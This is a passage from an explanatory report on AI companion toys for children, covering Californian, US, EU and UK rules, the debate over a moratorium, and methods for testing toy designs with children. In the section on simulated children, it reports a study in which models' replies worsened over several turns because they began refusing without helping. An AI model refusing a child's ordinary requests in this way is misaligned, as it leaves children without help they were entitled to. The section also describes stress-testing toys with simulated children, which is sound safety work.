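Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks, or asking for money to keep the relationship going. The chatbot must not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules are consistent with the argument that a chatbot should be warm but not claim to love the child. It is less clear how they apply to pretend play. If Bruno says in a story that he is scared of the dragon,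 a strict reader might call that a claim of emotion, even though the child invited it.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the enacted text lets the company either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child. Lecher describes a stricter rule, under which companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

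The penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The law also requires independent audits, but it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from this until 2032, which will excuse most start-ups.

There also seems to be a six-month gap between the old rules and the new ones. An earlier law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind them to take breaks, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains. SB 1119 deletes those duties, apparently from 1 January 2027, but its replacements for them don't start until July. Until then, companies would have no specific duty to tell children they are talking to AI, though they would still need a suicide protocol and would still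 have to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Responsible companies can keep the old notices running during the gap.

### Privacy law, Europe and the UK

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers services aimed at children under 13. A company needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information, which includes recordings of a child's voice. It doesn't need consent for a recording that it uses only to answer a request and then deletes immediately. Amendments that companies had to follow by 22 April 2026 also bar them from keeping children's data indefinitely. Companies now need separate consent to share the data with other companies, unless the service depends on the sharing. The regulator doesn't accept AI training as grounds for this exception. The act affects how a toy can record children and store their data, but it doesn't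 limit what the toy can say to them.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits a person's age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A toy that begged a lonely child not to leave might come close to breaking this rule, but proving significant harm would be hard. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It is obvious to an adult that a talking bear is a machine, but it may not be to a 4-year-old. Under the act's introductory notes, companies should consider age when a product is meant for children, but these notes guide interpretation and don't create duties of their own.

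The UK's children's code, which companies have had to follow since 2 September 2021, sets out how online services should handle children's data. It calls for strong privacy settings by default and discourages using data to keep children online. Under the code, a connected toy should show when it is collecting data, for example with a light, and avoid collecting it passively. Toys that listen whenever they are on fit poorly with that advice.

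In its non-binding guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, UNICEF asks governments and companies to protect children's privacy and safety, explain AI in ways children can understand, and involve children in design.

| Rule | Applies from | Main design choices affected | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting age | 2 February 2025 | Pressure to stay or spend | Any age |
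| EU AI Act, disclosure | 2 August 2026 | Saying that it is AI | Any age |
| UK children's code | 2 September 2021 | Recording, defaults, privacy notices | Five bands under 18 |
| US children's privacy rules, as amended | 22 April 2026 for most changes | Voice recordings, storage, sharing | Under 13 |
| California SB 867 | 1 January 2027 | Open, relationship-building talk in toys | Under 16 |
| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Memory, session length, praise, claims of feeling | Under 18 |

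### Is a pause on AI toys a good idea?

Supporters of California's pause argue that toy safety law developed around physical dangers such as choking and toxic paint, and needs time to catch up. Children Now (2026), which sponsored the bill, points out that one flaw in a toy's software could affect millions of children, and that an update can change a toy after a family has bought it. A toy that passed a safety test could therefore fail the same test after an update. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay adds, in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), that these toys can take time away from other people and from play that uses all the senses. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) makes a similar point with the rule that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy.

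The best objection to the ban is in the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, which argues that manufacturers have no reason to compete on safety if no level of safety makes a toy legal. Toy law normally identifies a hazard, sets a standard and penalises companies that don't meet it. The foundation also feared that the ban would cover tutoring tools, but it was writing about an earlier version that covered under-18s. The final law covers only physical products for play by under-16s, which weakens this second objection, though the law could still ban a talking robot that teaches spelling through games.

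PIRG's results suggest that pressure without a ban can work but can't be relied on. Kumma improved within a year of bad publicity, but Alilo promised a review and then failed again.

The pause may also move children from toys to other products. A family that can't buy a talking bear in California can still give a 6-year-old a chatbot on a tablet, and no special limits will apply to the chatbot until July 2027. That might be better or worse for the child, depending on the toy and the chatbot.

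The moratorium could also slow research. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, says in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that the pause gives lawmakers time to get protections right. But the bill doesn't require anyone to write a standard or fund a study, and it has no exemption for researchers who build a prototype. If nothing else happens, the toys will return in 2031, subject to SB 1119.

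The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay instead wants a ban that ends when independent tests show that the toys are safe. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that 52 MPs and peers have asked for much the same in the UK. A ban of this kind answers the Reason Foundation's main objection, because a safe enough toy could go on sale. But somebody would have to decide what "safe enough" means, and the groups might never agree, because a toy that passes every test for talk about knives and sex can still worry those who think a young child shouldn't have an artificial friend.

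We think a pause on open-ended toys is reasonable for children under about 8, given how easily some current toys fail and how little anyone knows about their long-term effects. The pause would be better with a published standard and a way for toys to return to sale by meeting it. People who put more weight on parents' freedom to choose, or who know a child helped by such a toy, could reasonably prefer strict standards without a ban.

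### Rules that treat a 6-year-old like a 16-year-old

The age limit in California's toy law changed twice in about eight months. The first version covered children aged 12 or under, as Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* (2026) records. Lawmakers then raised the limit to under 18 and finally lowered it to under 16, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). Limits like these are political compromises, so they aren't evidence of what children understand.

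SB 1119 defines a child as anyone under 18. It makes some distinctions at 16 but none between a 6-year-old and a 15-year-old, so both get the same one-hour session, or 120 replies at two a minute. That may be too short for a teenager revising for an exam, but it is far longer than most 6-year-olds should talk to a machine without a break. SB 243's break reminders come every three hours, so a young child who plays for 20 minutes at a time will never get one.

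The helpline option has the same problem, because a 6-year-old, unlike a 15-year-old, may not know what a crisis line is for. A product for young children should therefore alert a safe adult, even where the law would accept a link. SB 1119 requires notices in language that suits a child, which leaves room for a spoken version, but a company could satisfy that wording with a sentence written for teenagers that confuses younger children.

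The UK code comes closest to dealing with this. Its age bands include 0 to 5, 6 to 9 and 10 to 12, and it suggests audio or video explanations for children too young to read much. But the code is about data, so it doesn't cover how Bruno should answer a 6-year-old who says "I love you". The only guidance on that in the other rules described here is the Californian instruction that Bruno mustn't claim to feel love too.

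## How should a design be tested with children?

Even if a company follows every rule about Bruno the bear, it has to test him with children to learn whether a 6-year-old understands his answers. Suppose the company wants to know whether Bruno should sound like a person or a machine. It can test this in several ways, each suited to a slightly different question.

### What each method can show

Watching children play, or reading logs of their conversations, shows what they do, such as how long they talk and what they try when Bruno mishears them, but not why. Children can explain their reasons in interviews, and their drawings can reveal ideas nobody thought to ask about, such as one child's idea that there was a girl inside a smart speaker. But children's answers depend on how a question is worded, and some children try to please the adult who brought the toy.

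In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person operates what the child believes is an AI. This lets a company try out a voice before it has written the software, and the operator can stage the same misunderstanding for every child. The results may make the product look better than it will be, since people mishear less often than software does. Participants' answers may also depend on who or what they think they are talking to. In *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning*, adults found natural and synthetic voices about equally easy to understand, but thought the supposed computer understood them less well. Researchers who compare voices should therefore tell every child the same thing about who is speaking. After a Wizard of Oz study, they should also tell the children that a person was operating the AI.

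A randomised comparison gives the best evidence that a design feature causes an effect. If children are randomly assigned to hear different voices, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the voice, provided nothing else changed with it. The hidden-speaker experiment needed three groups for this reason. But each comparison tests only one or two features, usually in a quiet room on one afternoon.

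Home trials show whether children still want to use a design after several days, amid the noise and interruptions of family life. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day trial of a storytelling robot that used a language model, in the homes of ten children aged 4 to 6. The robot told up to four stories a day, built around words the parents had chosen. Eight days is long for this field but too short to show whether an attachment lasts. Eight of the ten children had taken part in earlier workshops on the robot's design, so they may have been unusually patient with it.

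### Children as design partners

Those workshops belong to a different tradition, in which children help decide what to build. Dangol and colleagues use Cooperative Inquiry, a method that treats children as equal partners because they are experts in being children. Adults and children get to know each other, make things together and build on one another's ideas, while the adults make sure that the children's ideas count. Dangol and colleagues began the sessions with Curio's toys with 15 minutes of snacks and chat. This probably helps, because a child who feels at ease with an adult will find it easier to say they dislike the adult's idea.

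Design partners are good at finding problems and suggesting alternatives, but a few of them can't show how common a problem is. Short sessions tend to bring out only immediate preferences, according to *Growing With the Condition* (2026), a paper on health technology for children. For example, children may enjoy a growly voice in the first hour but find it unbearable a few days later.

*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that young children value things they have made above equivalent things made by others. A company that designs a toy with children should therefore also test the finished design with children who had no part in it.

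### What 76 children did with toys they had designed

Xiao and colleagues built ToyTalk, a website where children design talking versions of their own toys. Seventy-six children aged 7 to 9 used it during a summer programme at five US primary schools, where their teachers ran the activities over two weeks. Each child uploaded a photo of a toy and answered questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?" A language model then played the part of the toy on a school computer.

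Most children wanted a kind character. Of the 71 designs the researchers could analyse, 48 described the toy as warm or cheerful, and 41 included a rule against rudeness. Few children asked for a clever toy, but once the toys could talk, about 61% of the 2,539 messages the children sent were tests of some kind.

| What the child tested | Share of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and personality | 33% | "What is your special job?" |
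| Knowledge | 32% | "What is the largest dinosaur?" |
| Abilities and limits | 21% | "Can you eat fried worms?" |
| Memory | 9% | "What's my name?" |
| Relationship with the child | 4% | "Do you like me?" |

Nineteen children tested the toy by telling it something false to see whether it would correct them. One said that the Very Hungry Caterpillar ate two pears on Wednesday (in the book it was Tuesday), and repeated the claim after the toy corrected it. The classes were reading that book and had a lesson on AI mistakes, so children at home would probably test a toy's knowledge less often.

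The researchers found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy didn't behave as the child evidently expected. In 36 of them, the toy had forgotten something or contradicted its own identity. In 48 episodes, children corrected, reminded or clarified aloud, as in "Your name is Will", and in 17 they checked later whether the toy had got it right.

Children changed the settings and tested the toy again only three times. One child had designed a fisherman, but the toy said it wasn't one. The child rewrote the toy's purpose and asked, "What about now?" The toy was still wrong, so the child rewrote the purpose again.

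Children aged 7 to 9 should therefore have controls in the conversation as well as on a settings page. These children had filled in the settings themselves, could reopen them at any time and had a lesson on improving them. They may have thought of a forgetful toy as someone to remind, or just found it quicker to type another message. When a child says "Your name is Will", the toy could ask "Shall I keep that name?" and show a save button. Xiao and colleagues similarly recommend showing children when the system has saved a correction, and letting them inspect and change what the toy remembers. The button should work for names and favourite colours, but not for a child's instruction that the toy is a real person.

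ToyTalk used a small language model from 2024, which received only the 12 most recent messages and a summary of the earlier ones. A better model would probably contradict itself less often. Children's habit of correcting ToyTalk in conversation seems more likely to persist with newer toys.

The logs are much weaker evidence of what the children believed. One child named a toy Mia and asked it the next day, "what's your name". Xiao and colleagues treat this as a test of memory, but the child may just have been saying hello, and the log would look the same either way. "Do you like me?" is just as hard to interpret. Logs also don't show when a child expects something, sees the toy do otherwise and carries on without comment. Xiao and colleagues suggest adding observation, interviews, or sessions in which children look back at their own conversations and explain them. Even five minutes of this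 on the same day could settle what a puzzling message meant.

### How many children are enough?

Suppose the company gives each voice to half the children and compares their scores on a story test. A medium effect, Cohen's *d* of 0.5, would be a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 80% power, the number of children needed in each group is roughly:

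n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a medium effect, 15.7 / 0.25 gives 63, and a more exact calculation gives 64.

| Children in each group | Effect detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a medium effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 34% |
| 40 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 394 | 0.20 | Over 99% |

A study with 40 children in each group will miss a real medium effect two times in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" between two voices doesn't mean they work equally well. If the natural voice came out ahead by 0.1 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result, would run from about −0.34 to 0.54. That range includes effects that should lead the company to drop the natural voice and effects that should lead it to adopt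 it. The comparison of GPT-4 with a human storyteller in *Mathemyths* could reliably detect only a difference of nearly a whole standard deviation or more.

Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With 40 children in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true size.

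Testing whole classes takes even more children, because classmates tend to resemble one another. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes of 25, the company has to multiply the number of children in each group by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, which raises it from 64 to 218.

### What most studies leave out

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s using chatbots based on large language models. Most of the studies consisted of one session or a few short ones. Eighteen had a first author working in the United States, and 28 used OpenAI's GPT models. The studies included 12-year-olds most often and children aged 6 and under much less often.

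A sample can also cover only a narrow group of children within a country. In the study of *Lilo* (2026), a Hebrew-language system for practising digital communication, all the children owned smartphones and most had highly educated parents. They became more confident in a single session, but perhaps only about the situation they had practised.

New papers often describe old systems, as the ToyTalk paper does, because a study can take more than a year to run and publish. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the exact model and instructions they used, then repeating the most important comparison on a newer model.

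Many questionnaires were written for adults, and children may interpret them differently. One LUMI pupil, for example, called a deliberately wrong chatbot trustworthy. Whether children like a design is easier to measure, but it's a poor substitute for other outcomes. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) asked thirty 5- and 6-year-olds whether they wanted to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or a person. The children preferred the Echo but didn't trust it more than the person. A company that measured only preference could easily have reported it as trust. Neither result shows whether the children learned anything or were better off.

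### Can a simulated child go first?

A company should find out whether its toy talks about unsafe topics, such as knives, before a child uses it. It can instruct a second language model to play a 6-year-old and run thousands of conversations with the toy overnight.

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested 13 models with a simulated child aged 7 to 11. Several models' replies got noticeably worse over five turns, mainly because the models began to refuse without helping or became less supportive. Telling the models the child's age improved their replies but didn't stop the decline. The researchers also tested the models with single questions they wrote themselves. Of 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them, about a quarter told the child to go to a parent or relative without any caution about which one.

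Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, found that models were less safe with simulated 6-to-8-year-olds than with simulated 9-to-11-year-olds, scoring 0.715 against 0.797 out of 1. They say their simulated children use plausible language, but don't claim that the simulations behave like real children.

That caution is justified, because human raters found only 70 of 100 messages from Arif and colleagues' simulated child clearly childlike. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks based on a children's intelligence test. When told to act as a 7-year-old, GPT-5.4 still got a perfect score for remembering sequences of digits and scored slightly higher overall than when it acted as a 16-year-old. A simulated 7-year-old like this will remember the start of a long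 answer after a real child has forgotten it.

Real children are less predictable than children simulated by a language model. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (Woloszyn and Gagl, 2025) compared texts by 251 German pupils, aged 9.6 on average, with texts by a version of GPT-4 that was told to describe the same picture stories as a child of that age would. The pupils used 6,364 different words and the model used 3,855, although it wrote about 70% more text.

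If a toy fails with a simulated child, that is a good reason to fix it, but passing is only weak evidence that the toy is safe. If 3,000 simulated conversations contain no dangerous reply, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000 for similar conversations, but real children will have other kinds. Simulations also can't show what a 6-year-old believes or learns. After fixing the problems found in simulation, the company should have adults try to make the toy fail, then let a few children use it with a researcher beside them.

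### A test of Bruno's voice

Earlier studies of adults and students have produced conflicting results about synthetic voices. *Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents’ image and voice* describes a "voice effect" that favours human narration. But *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which undergraduates remembered as much from a synthetic voice as from a human one. Poorly matched voices may explain some of the conflict. *Voice and Choice* describes an experiment in which the human and synthetic voices differed by 79% in pitch and 8% in speed, so either difference could have affected the results.

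The company can avoid this by recording one actor and processing a copy to make it sound metallic, so that both versions have the same words, pauses and intonation. This tests whether it matters that Bruno *sounds* artificial, which is the useful question now that many synthetic voices sound natural.

| Part of the test | Plan |
|---|---|
| Children | 144 aged 5–6 and 144 aged 8–9, none of whom helped design Bruno |
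| Groups | Chance assigns 72 children of each age to each voice, which leaves about 64 if one in ten drops out |
| Sessions | Three in two weeks, with identical stories and answers; every child hears that Bruno is a computer program |
| Belief | "Is a person talking to you now, or a computer?" and "Can Bruno feel sad?", each followed by "How do you know?" |
| Trust | Bruno gives ten answers, three of them wrong; the child says which to believe |
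| Learning | The child retells a story and explains six new words to a puppet; the scorer doesn't know which voice the child heard |
| Follow-up | The belief and learning questions again after six weeks |

The trust task measures how often children accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and a voice can plausibly affect both. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, adults rated a model's information as more accurate when they heard it in a synthetic voice than when they only read it. The follow-up matters because Kory Westlund and colleagues found that the benefit of an expressive voice was clearest weeks later.

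Parents should give written consent, and children should give their own agreement, called assent. *Adapting AI to the Moment* (2026) obtained both from 21 parent–child pairs and had someone monitor the AI's output during each session. Bruno's recorded lines wouldn't need live monitoring, but free conversation would. A child should be able to stop by saying "I'm done" or handing over a red card, and still keep the thank-you gift. Before going home, every child should hear which three answers were wrong.

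The company should also decide in advance which results would change its plan. Suppose it plans to use the artificial voice and is willing to accept a loss of up to 0.35 standard deviations of learning at the six-week follow-up. With both ages combined, about 128 children hear each voice. If the voices are equally good, the test has an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large. That is a fairly large loss to accept, but lowering the limit to 0.2 would require nearly 400 children for each voice.

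If the confidence interval rules out a learning loss as large as the allowed 0.35, and children who heard the artificial voice were less likely to think a person was talking or to believe wrong answers, the company should keep that voice. If the whole interval lies beyond 0.35, it should switch to the natural voice and find another way to remind children what Bruno is. If the interval includes 0.35, the result is inconclusive, and the company should test more children before choosing. If the interval rules out that loss but children's beliefs about who is talking and their trust in wrong answers don't differ between the voices, the artificial voice has no demonstrated benefit, and the company can use whichever voice children find easier to understand.

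Children aged 5 and 9 may need different voices, but this test could reliably detect a difference in the voice's effect between the two ages only if it were at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Similar results at both ages would be only weak evidence that one voice suits both.
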